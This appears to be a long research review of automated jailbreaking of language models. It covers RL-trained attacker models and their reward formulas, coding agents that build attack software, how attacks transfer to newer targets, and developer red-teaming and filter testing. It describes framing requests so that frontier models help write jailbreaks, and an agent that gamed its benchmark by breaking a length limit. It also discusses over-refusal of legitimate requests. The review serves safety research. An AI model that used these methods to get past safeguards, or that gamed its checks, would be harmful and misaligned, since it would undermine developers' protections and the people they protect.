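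Suppose that a human tester is as good an attacker as a model that scores 0.85. The median line then predicts the following:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of the tester |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 31% |
| 0.92 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

The weak point is the assumption that a person's exam score indicates their skill at jailbreaking. The 22 attackers were all language models, for which the two are correlated, but a good human tester may know a great deal about how models fail and very little about chemistry or law.

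Scale AI's six testers got GPT-4o to comply with 98% of the requests. With the median k and b, an attacker would need MMLU-Pro odds about 15 times the target's to do that. If GPT-4o scored 0.70, the testers would have to score about 0.97 across all 14 subjects, which is hardly believable. Part of the mismatch comes from the conditions, since several testers could work on the same request and GPT-4o may have been easier to jailbreak than the median target. But people also seem to have skills that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure.

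People also get better at attacking as they read about new attacks, share what works and use software, including other language models. A tester who lets a strong model draft the messages gets a better attacker with every release. The forecast is most convincing for someone who works alone, without tools, and has to out-argue the target in conversation. It is less convincing for a tester who looks for odd technical weaknesses, since a more capable target might have just as many of those, or new ones.

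In principle, a developer could easily test this forecast by having the same testers attack each new model and its predecessors, with the same time limit and no AI help. If the forecast is right, the testers' success should fall most between successive models when the gain in capability is largest.

### Attackers stronger than 0.62

The strongest attacker in the study scored only about 0.62. The study used no jailbroken frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because outsiders can't unlock a closed model. It therefore includes many cases of a weaker model attacking a stronger one, but none of a frontier model attacking an equally capable one.

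In the worked examples, the 5% estimate for an attacker at 0.62 against a target at 0.85 is within the range of attackers that the group tested, but the 80% estimate for the reverse, with an attacker at 0.85, is not. An attacker at 0.62 has an equally large advantage only over a target at about 0.32 or below, which means an old or very small model. Reaching 80% therefore requires assuming that only the size of the gap matters, so that a frontier model does as well against a decent model as a decent model does against a weak one. Weak targets are also where the early Llama models departed so far from the line.

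Scale AI's experiment offers a rough check of the slope with stronger attackers. The best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first version, with a 24% success rate, and o3 in the second, with 60.5%. On the median slope, that increase corresponds to a difference in MMLU-Pro odds of a factor of about 2.5, such as between scores of 0.70 and 0.85. This is a plausible gap between the two models, so the slope may also hold for stronger attackers. However, this is only one comparison, and the hidden judge changed between versions.

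Another limit is that MMLU-Pro may no longer separate the strongest models. Once they all score near the top, much of the remaining difference may come from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and the logit magnifies it. With an attacker at 0.88 and a target at 0.90, the formula predicts 24% instead of the 31% for equal models, but that two-point gap may be only luck with badly written questions.

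The opposite error is more serious. Two models could differ greatly in ability and still both score about 0.90 because the exam has no harder questions. The formula would then predict a 31% success rate, as it does for equally capable models, when the weaker model's actual rate against the stronger one might be a few per cent. Anyone using the formula on current models would need to refit it with a measure that still distinguishes between them.

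### How far behind are attackers with open weights?

Anyone with enough computing power can unlock a model whose weights are public. For these attackers, the capability gap that matters is between the best open-weight models and the closed models they attack.

The score of 0.62 understates how capable open-weight models were, even in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The version of DeepSeek-R1 released two days after Panfilov and colleagues posted their paper scores 142.2 on this scale. That is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), a leading closed model from three months earlier, and some way below o3 (147.3). However, unlocking a model of DeepSeek-R1's size takes much more computing power than unlocking a small one.

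In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, or by 8 ECI points. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points. The gap has stayed roughly constant, so the success rate should too, if ECI points translate evenly into the formula's scale.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro were released three days apart in April 2026. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, which is 7.8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had reached 153.5 five months earlier. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

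ECI points can't go straight into the formula because k and b were fitted to MMLU-Pro scores, so the effect of an 8-point gap depends on how ECI points convert to the logit scale. If each ECI point were worth 0.05 on that scale, an attacker 8 points behind would have a δ of −0.4 and a predicted success rate of about 19%. At 0.1 per point, the success rate would be about 10%. Both conversion rates are invented, but they show that such an attacker could still do considerably better than the 5% in the second worked case.

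The gap may also be wider than it looks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that some of this may be an artefact, because people often run private benchmarks on open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. If the true gap were 16 points, the two predictions would fall to about 10% and 3%.

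If open models reach a closed model's level four months after its release, the capability gap at that point is zero on any scale, so the median formula predicts a 31% attack success rate without any conversion between scales. The attacker's advantage then grows for as long as the older model stays in use. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that better open models increase the risk to existing systems.

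Four months is an average over many skills, and open models lag further behind in some of them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, and open models were about 7 months behind on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly. If persuasion makes a good attacker, the relevant lag is in persuasion, and it might be shorter or longer than either of these.

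However, an attacker doesn't have to use an open-weight model. Scale AI used a single conversation to persuade closed models to attack, and someone who can do the same with the newest model has an attacking model as capable as the newest target on the day of its release. There is then no lag, and only the refusal training that still works after the persuasion limits the attacking model.

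## Attackers trained for the task, and agents that design attacks

The capability-gap formula predicts an attacker's success from its score on a general exam, but a small model trained to write jailbreaks can do much better than predicted. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2 1B to attack Llama-3.1 8B, which has about eight times as many parameters. The smaller model jailbroke the larger one on 84% of 50 harmful requests, counting the best of 25 prompts for each. If the attacker scored 0.20 on the exam and the target scored 0.45 (invented figures), the formula would predict a success rate of about 5%.

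So a strong attacker doesn't have to be a strong general model, at least against one fairly small target from its own family. Later work tested larger and newer targets. Some researchers kept training the attacker during the attack, and others had coding agents (language models that write and run software) devise the attacks.

### What the training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For an attacker, the obvious score is whether a judge reports a jailbreak. But a well-defended target refuses almost every early attempt, so nearly all score zero and the scores don't distinguish the attempts that came closest.

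Li and colleagues avoided this by using a score that varies even when the target refuses. The score was the probability that the target would start its answer the way a compliant answer starts, which they could calculate because they had the target's weights. A judge also checked that the answers were harmful, since an attacker can learn to elicit a compliant opening with nothing harmful after it. An 8B attacker succeeded on 42% of requests after initial training on ordinary conversations and on 98% after reinforcement learning.

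*Jailbreak-R1* first trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 example attacks, then had it practise writing prompts that were varied but kept to the request. The model next attacked a badly weakened version of the target, followed by two progressively stronger versions. A weakened target complies more often, so the attacker gets useful scores from the start.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tested a similar idea on much larger targets, using a 9-billion-parameter attacker against Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They chose requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts. After training against progressively less weakened versions of gpt-oss-120b, the attacker succeeded in 26% to 61% of single attempts on the original, depending on the request. An attacker trained directly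 on the original succeeded on only one of the four requests.

The training must have taught the attacker something, because more sampling can't plausibly explain a rise from no successes in thousands of attempts to 61% per attempt. However, the same judge scored both the training and the final test, so some of what the attacker learned may be how to satisfy that judge. Results on Gemma were less consistent, ranging from under 1% to 50% when the target didn't reason before answering.

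*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) also supports using graded scores. The researchers scored answers by their similarity to a reference answer, and adding a large bonus for success brought no measurable gain. Training on only five questions gave consistently worse results.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Once an attacker finds a trick that works, training makes the attacker use it more often. The attacker then tries other approaches less, so those approaches earn fewer rewards and become rarer still. Some of Li and colleagues' attackers ended up relying mainly on one trick. Testers learn little more from 25 attempts with the same trick than from one, and a developer who blocks that trick may wrongly conclude that the target model is now safe.

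Their remedy was to train several attackers in sequence and penalise each for prompts that its predecessors would have been likely to write. With p(y|x) as the target's probability of giving the wanted answer y to prompt x, the reward was

log p(y|x) − λ · log q(x|y)

where q is the probability that the earlier attackers would write x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first attacker succeeded on 98% of requests and the next three on 80% to 88%, so finding new tricks cost some success. Using all four together restored the 98%, with much more varied prompts.

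*Jailbreak-R1* gives a failed attack a reward of 0 and a successful one a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the other prompts in its group. The bonus depends on how each prompt ranks by difference, so the most unusual prompt gets the full bonus even if all the prompts are nearly identical. The paper measures difference in wording and meaning, but two prompts can differ in both and still exploit the same weakness.

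The example attacks also seem to have contributed to the variety. Against GPT-4o, a version of the attacker without them scored 0.863 for diversity, compared with 0.987 for the full version, and succeeded 53.5% of the time instead of 62%. The team drew the examples from a collection that includes tactics people had used in real conversations, so the attacker didn't discover all of its tactics on its own.

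### Learning during the attack

Most attackers' weights stay fixed during an attack. PAIR, for example, adds earlier failures to the attacker's context but doesn't update its weights. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights during the attack on each request. In its main set-up, the attacker writes eight prompts, and the software scores the target's answers and makes a small update to the attacker's weights before the next eight. After 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, the software discards the updates and starts the next request with the original attacker.

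An attack succeeds if any of the 120 prompts works, so the attacker needs one excellent prompt, not a high average score. Suppose one style of prompt always gets a partial answer scoring 0.4 out of 1, while another gets nothing 95% of the time and a full jailbreak the other 5%. Training for the average would favour the first style, which averages 0.4 to the second's 0.05. But over 120 independent attempts, the first style would never succeed, while the second would succeed at least once 99.8% of the time.

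The standard method for this kind of training, GRPO, gives each prompt a weight of (r − μ)/σ, where r is its score, μ the group's average and σ the standard deviation. A positive weight makes similar prompts more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Red-TTT instead uses

exp(βr) / Σ exp(βr) − 1/n

where the sum runs over all n prompts in the update and β controls how strongly the best ones dominate. The table shows both weights for an invented group of eight prompts, with β = 3.

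| Prompts in the group | Weight under GRPO | Weight under Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| One with a score of 2 | +1.98 | +0.74 |
| Three with a score of 1 | +0.54 each | −0.08 each |
| Four with a score of 0 | −0.90 each | −0.12 each |

GRPO encourages the three middling prompts, which together get almost as much weight as the best one, while Red-TTT discourages them. Hu and colleagues raise β from round to round, so the early updates resemble GRPO and the later ones concentrate on the best prompts. They also reuse the best prompts from earlier rounds, because the attacker might not write them again.

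They tested this on the 200 standard HarmBench requests with three attackers, all using Qwen2.5-7B: the model as released, the model following a published procedure for rewriting requests, and the trained Jailbreak-R1 attacker. The table gives the average success rate of the three.

| Target | 120 attempts without learning | 120 attempts with Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
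| gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Red-TTT improved the result for all 12 pairs of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 points. A single attempt succeeded only about 8.5% of the time on average. Repetition added about 47 points, and learning added another 16.5. Without learning, the untrained attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT against Llama-3-8B.

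The same pair also provides the evidence that training for the best prompt matters. Success fell from 66% to 50% when the group switched to GRPO's weights, compared with 49% for no learning. The results of these variations are all even whole percentages, as they would be if the group ran them on only 50 requests. If so, the 16-point fall is weaker evidence than it appears.

Red-TTT's training score includes the HarmBench classifier that also decides the final result, so some of the gain could have come from optimizing for that classifier. The researchers had a Gemini model rescore the untrained attacker's results under two other sets of criteria, and Red-TTT still scored higher.

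With the same 7B model and budget, PAIR and TAP did worse than independent attempts in every case, so the model apparently learned little from reading about its failures. Stronger models may learn more this way. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested an internal OpenAI model that tried to make a target break its developer's instructions. The model succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier attempts than when it made the same number of attempts independently. General capability may therefore partly substitute for updating the attacker's weights.

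### Coding agents that write the attack

Two groups used Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to write attack software and improve it without human help. The agent changed the code, tested it, read the results and tried again.

*Claudini* (2026), by researchers at Tübingen, Imperial College London and the research training programme MATS, gave an agent the code and results of more than 30 published attacks, a computing cluster, and a test with a fixed computing budget. These attacks optimise near-gibberish strings, and the agent wrote better methods for optimising them rather than writing the strings itself.

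The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. On 40 harmful requests that the agent hadn't seen, its best method got the screening model to pass 80% as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The agent found its method in the second of two independent runs. The first run reached 75% with a quite different method, so the result wasn't due to one lucky run.

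The researchers also had the agent develop methods for making three small models output random text. They then tried these methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The best ones made it output a fixed word in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best human-designed method after automatic tuning. Making a model output a harmless word is far from a jailbreak, but the methods did work on a larger, more defended model that the agent had never attacked.

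Most of the progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. Without the library of earlier attacks, the agent's best training error was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even with internet access. After running out of real improvements, the agent started to game the test, for example by exceeding the limit on string length. This lowered the training error but didn't help on new requests.

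The agents' results also didn't follow their general ability. Kimi K2.6, an open model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and better than GPT-5.5, although it scores well below GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch index. The agents used different coding tools, which may partly explain these results.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from Microsoft, gave an agent a program that writes jailbreaks in ordinary language, with nine techniques to start from. The agent could attack only by sending messages, and three judges from different developers reported on every attempt. The study compared three levels of freedom for the agent over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, success averaged 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add techniques, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

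The group then selected 200 successful prompts from each of two longer runs and sent them to other models. Prompts from the run against easier targets succeeded an average of 40.0% of the time across five models that the agent hadn't attacked, compared with 23.0% for the best existing collection. This isn't quite a comparison of machine and human ingenuity, because four of the eight existing collections were apparently plain harmful requests with no jailbreak added, though the best one did contain attacks.

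Gautam and colleagues say hard targets forced the agent to invent new kinds of attack. Two techniques produced 97% of the successes against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, but one resembles Bijection, the invented-code attack that Scale AI had already listed in early 2025. The agent's instructions also included a list of techniques and hints about frontier models. As with *Claudini*, the agent was good at finding and adapting what worked, but there is less evidence that it can invent a new kind of attack.

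### Do the attacks work on newer targets?

Li and colleagues' attacks transferred well within one family of models but poorly outside it. Prompts developed against Llama-3.1 8B jailbroke Llama-3.3 70B on 98% of requests, but GPT-4o on at most 28% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 26%. When the group replaced the real conversations in the initial training with synthetic ones, the success rate stayed at 100% on the original target but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and 0% on Sonnet. The real conversations may have contained human-written jailbreaks, which would explain much of the earlier transfer.

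Jailbreak-R1 reported that its attacker had a success rate of 58.5% on Llama-3-8B and 62% on GPT-4o, whereas Hu and colleagues measured only 5% to 15.5% per attempt on their four targets. Newer targets can't fully explain the gap, because the rate on Llama-3-8B was also only 6%. Some of the gap may come from differences in testing, since Hu and colleagues added a check for refusal phrases and the original test may have allowed five attempts. But even five independent attempts at 6% would reach only about 27%, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

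Across 120 attempts, the trained attacker outperformed the same model without the training by 15.5 points on Llama-3-8B and by 31.5 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far newer model. With only one attempt, the trained attacker did slightly worse on Llama-3-8B, as one might expect from training that rewards variety.

AutoRISE reports the steepest falls in success rate. Prompts developed against the easier targets succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini but only 3% on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. OpenAI released o4-mini within days of GPT-4.1-mini, so stronger safeguards probably matter more than a model's age. When the agent spent 150 rounds working directly on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, its prompts succeeded 12.2% and 26.8% of the time, respectively.

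These were fixed prompts, and an attacker that can retrain or revise its prompts should do better. Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers on eight requests and tested them on 39 others against the same target. On Gemma 4 31B, the attackers succeeded in 44% of single attempts on the new requests, and an earlier training method reached 60%. An attacker's training therefore seems to carry over to new requests much better than to new targets, so anyone relying on a trained attacker may have to retrain it for each major model release.

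### Cost, access and refusals

Retraining is difficult when the target is a closed model. The methods need different kinds of access:

| Attacker | Access to the target | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with instructions (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Messages | Low, according to the researchers |
| Small trained model (Li and colleagues) | Weights during training | Time on one machine with eight data-centre GPUs |
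| Small trained model (Burzyński and colleagues) | Weights, to make weakened versions | Training against a series of large models |
| Small model that learns during the attack (Hu and colleagues) | Messages | 120 messages per request, plus the weight updates |
| Coding agent (Gautam and colleagues) | Messages | $116 and 15.4 hours for both runs |
| Coding agent (*Claudini*) | Weights | Usage fees and a GPU cluster |

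An off-the-shelf frontier model is the simplest choice against a closed target, and it can adapt to an unfamiliar target within a conversation. Coding agents are cheap too. Based on Gautam and colleagues' figures, each successful jailbreak costs about 7 cents against the easier targets and 29 cents against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

Small attackers can also refuse. When Burzyński and colleagues trained theirs directly on the original target, it often refused to write any prompts and so learned nothing, unless they had first trained it not to refuse. Under the earlier training method, attackers trained on a single request often still refused at the end. Even with the refusals removed in advance, only one of three runs found a jailbreak. The attackers that started on weakened targets didn't need this preparation, probably because almost any real attempt earned a reward early on.

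Frontier models usually refuse to help with jailbreaks, but both groups got Claude Opus 4.6 to do this work with ordinary instructions. It may have helped that they asked the model to improve programs that write jailbreaks, rather than to write jailbreaks itself. In *Claudini*, the agent wrote only optimisation code. In *AutoRISE*, other models wrote the prompts, and the software discarded any output that began like a refusal.

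Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red by giving a strong general model specialised training in attacking, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It succeeded in far more scenarios from a public competition than GPT-5.5 did with similar access to the target. The scenarios involved instructions hidden in material that a model reads, not requests for forbidden content, so the result may not fully apply to jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that such training can make even a frontier model much better at attacking. Only the developer can train a closed model this way.

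## How developers use frontier models to attack their own releases

A developer that has trained an attacker model can use that model's attacks to harden its next release before making it public. OpenAI describes how it does this in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, with the attacker and a group of defender models learning at the same time. Each training scenario specified which text the attacker controlled, such as an email or part of a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Training both sides together discourages the attacker from relying on one trick, as some of Li and colleagues' attackers did, because the trick stops earning rewards once the defenders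 learn to resist it.

The GPT-Red announcement doesn't mention a separate step to remove the model's refusals. That step may have been unnecessary, because an attacker that refuses gets no reward, so training would make refusals rarer.

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections, which try to make a model follow instructions that it should ignore. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. Many of GPT-Red's successes wouldn't meet that definition. In one demonstration, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

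OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios unlike those GPT-Red was trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%. The gap was much smaller in Scale AI's experiment, where the best model and the human testers both succeeded almost every time. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so some of GPT-Red's lead may come from making more attempts.

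### One attacker, successive releases

OpenAI ran GPT-Red against its successive releases in scenarios it had kept out of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded less often against each new release, and only 0.05% of its direct injections (those a user types in) worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest one tested. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

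A model can also become harder to attack just by refusing more requests or becoming less capable. OpenAI checked for both and found no loss of general ability or rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

The targets clearly improved, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. The test therefore used new scenarios but an attacker the target had already been trained against. The 0.05% result shows that a developer can fix nearly all the weaknesses that one attacker finds, but a different attacker may find others.

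In a hypothetical example, last year's attacker breaks last year's model on 60% of requests and this year's model on 5%. A test that still used last year's attacker would show a twelvefold improvement. But if this year's attacker breaks this year's model on 60% of requests, someone with up-to-date tools succeeds as often as before. Hardening has kept pace with attackers only if the newest attacker's success rate against the newest model stays level or falls, and the developer must not have used that attacker in training.

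OpenAI reports that it kept finding new threats to existing models as it scaled up GPT-Red's training. A test built from the previous attacker's prompts would have missed these threats.

### The jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and this time published results for harmful requests as well as prompt injections. Its safety report for the release, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI had attacker models, including GPT-Red, write these prompts to jailbreak its earlier models. It then tested old and new models on them with the product's filters switched off. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

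| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

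The error margins imply roughly 350 to 400 prompts in each row, so chance can't explain the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. OpenAI doesn't name the judge that scored the answers or give the number of attempts per prompt.

Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presented the cyber result, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as evidence of progress. OpenAI later warned in the system card that the older models were bound to score badly because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. *Path to Astra* didn't include this warning.

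The choice of prompts alone can make a newer model look more robust than an older one. Suppose each model complies with a random 20% of prompts. If a developer keeps only the prompts that beat the older model, the older model has refused none of them, while the newer one will refuse 80%. Astra's real improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

Safety results for biology requests depend heavily on the choice of prompts. On a separate set of severe requests, drawn from synthetic examples, earlier testing and real use, OpenAI rated 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers as safe, but the model refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in the jailbreak set. Astra did well on both, with 99.8% on the first set and 98.2% on the jailbreak set. Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should measure safety on plain requests separately from resistance to jailbreaks,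 because a model that reliably refuses plain requests may still be jailbroken.

To make the jailbreak test less dependent on attacks Astra had been trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data. The table combines the two halves, and Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts overall. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused 83% of that attacker's prompts, so its training did carry over to an attacker it wasn't trained on.

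However, that attacker was also writing for earlier models. Gautam and colleagues found that prompts developed against easier targets work much less often than those developed against the target itself. A fair test of Astra would have to include prompts developed against Astra.

Comparing the three GPT-6 models also partly tests whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak, since OpenAI gave all three the same types of data and training. In four of the five rows, the more capable models refused more, as Panfilov and colleagues would predict. The exception is cyber, where Luna, the least capable, did better than Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. The models may also have received different amounts of robustness training, so the pattern doesn't prove that capability was the cause.

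### Adaptive attackers and the number of attempts

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that converse with it and adapt to its answers. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better against them than earlier OpenAI models did. This result is stronger evidence than the one from the fixed set, because these attackers could adapt to Astra.

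If an attacker gets n attempts, Astra succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so a model that rarely fails can still score poorly when n is large.

Anthropic also measures success over many attempts. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for 200-attempt campaigns that use reinforcement learning. Comparing such a figure with another developer's single-attempt rate could badly misrank the two models.

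Outside researchers have also tested Anthropic's newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian institute AI4I, tests Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, run with a toolkit in which one model attacks another. The researchers' summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, so a test using only those methods would have found almost no weaknesses. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts.

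In the same study, three judge models reviewed every apparent success, and a majority had to agree that the attack had worked. Majority voting can reduce false positives, which matters with hundreds of thousands of attempts. If each judge wrongly accepted 10% of failed attacks, independently of the others, a majority would wrongly accept only 2.8%. The judges didn't review attacks that the original scoring had marked as failures, so any successes it missed stayed uncounted, and the final rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

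OpenAI also reports an outside comparison between releases, though for prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested both models with the same 1,810 attacks, taken from competitions it had held earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, so Astra resisted these attacks better. But the attacks all predate Astra's release, so the comparison has the same limitation as OpenAI's fixed set.

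### Testing the model with its filters on

The refusal rates in the table measure how often the model itself refuses. The finished product also has filters, which can block answers that the model does not refuse to give.

OpenAI uses other models to screen a target model's answers, which Hagendorff and colleagues had thought would be too slow and expensive. It reduces the cost by screening in two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model evaluates only those conversations and blocks or allows the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the target model's internal activity and can pause an answer while it is being written.

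OpenAI's automated attackers also tested Astra with these protections in place. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned. One part of this testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the target. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, that would have cost about $200,000, while Gautam and colleagues spent $116 on their two runs.

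In much of this work, the attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, which ordinary users can't see. An attacker with that information can tell why an attempt failed, so OpenAI's testers had an advantage over outsiders with the same model.

OpenAI found that previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on a standard benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. The search for new methods found other jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI responded with new protections, but it doesn't say how many of these jailbreaks it found or how often they worked, so outsiders can't work out how much harder Astra was to break than its predecessor when both had their filters on.

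Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block while leaving the model able to do the task well. This is a sensible way to rank threats, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse. But the criteria are stricter than HarmBench's standard for a successful attack, so the firms may still have got some forbidden answers.

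Stronger protections also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the protected version of Astra with harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

### Should models refuse to attack other models?

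OpenAI keeps GPT-Red away from the public so that malicious users can't exploit it. Hagendorff and colleagues call on developers to train ordinary frontier models to refuse to act as jailbreak agents, as well as to resist jailbreaks themselves. They worry that one capable reasoning model can now replace a team of skilled people, which makes attacks cheap and easy to repeat.

If such refusals held, a malicious user would have to use an unlocked open-weight model, which would usually be several months behind the newest targets. The refusals would help most just after a new model came out, and less as open models caught up.

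So far, though, refusals haven't been very reliable. Scale AI reused one conversation to get most of the models it tested to attack other models. Two other groups gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary instructions to improve attack software, and it complied. More training might make refusals more reliable, but the task is hard to recognise because an attacker model's messages can each look harmless, and a user can present the work as fiction, persuasion practice or software development.

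An honest tester usually describes the work as jailbreak research, which may trigger a refusal that a malicious user could avoid by lying about the purpose. Rahman and colleagues described their task as safety testing, but most models still refused, so they had to use small Qwen models as attackers.

Refusals can also distort a developer's own measurements. On a test of troubleshooting in biology laboratories, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If OpenAI adjusted the score by leaving out the questions Astra refused, then Astra refused about 24% of the test. In that case, the adjusted score accurately measures Astra's ability only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. Refusals cause the same problem when researchers measure a model's skill as an attacker.

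The case for training models to refuse depends on whether refusals would hinder malicious users more than they hinder testers. At present they probably don't, because refusals are easy to get around for anyone willing to do so, and many academic groups would rather not or lack the computing power to unlock a large model. This could change if refusals became much harder to bypass, but outside researchers would still need another source of strong attackers or have to rely on what developers publish about their own models. Most of the results for Astra come from OpenAI's own attackers and tests.

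### What vetted testers can get

One compromise is for models to accept more requests from people the developer has checked than from the public. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Applicants must verify their identity and secure their accounts, and OpenAI continues to monitor their use. The table shows OpenAI's figures for how much of three kinds of task Astra would complete with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

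| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that demonstrates a security flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks on computer systems | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| A separate test with arbitrary cyber requests | not given here | 3.5% |

A developer can therefore relax refusals for one kind of work while keeping most of them elsewhere. This is encouraging for jailbreak research, where a tester needs a model that will write attacks on other models but not one that will explain how to make a weapon. The two may be harder to separate in practice, because writing an attack requires knowing what forbidden content to aim for, and judging whether the target has complied may require understanding that content.

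OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, open to approved life-science organisations. It also gave SecureBio a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which answers biology questions that the public model would refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's knowledge. The four private testing firms could see which layer of protection had blocked an attempt, which let them look for weak points more systematically.

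This access makes it easier to study Astra as a target or measure its knowledge. OpenAI doesn't list attacks on other companies' language models among the work these programmes cover, and it doesn't describe any way for outsiders to use GPT-Red. A university group would need a different arrangement to compare targets from several developers using a frontier attacker that won't refuse.

Rahman and colleagues propose restricted testing facilities. A developer or public institute could run such a facility by hosting the attacker model on its own computers and letting approved researchers choose the requests and targets. The researchers would receive the transcripts but never the model's weights. They would need permission from the targets' developers, since a successful test would make someone else's product generate harmful content.

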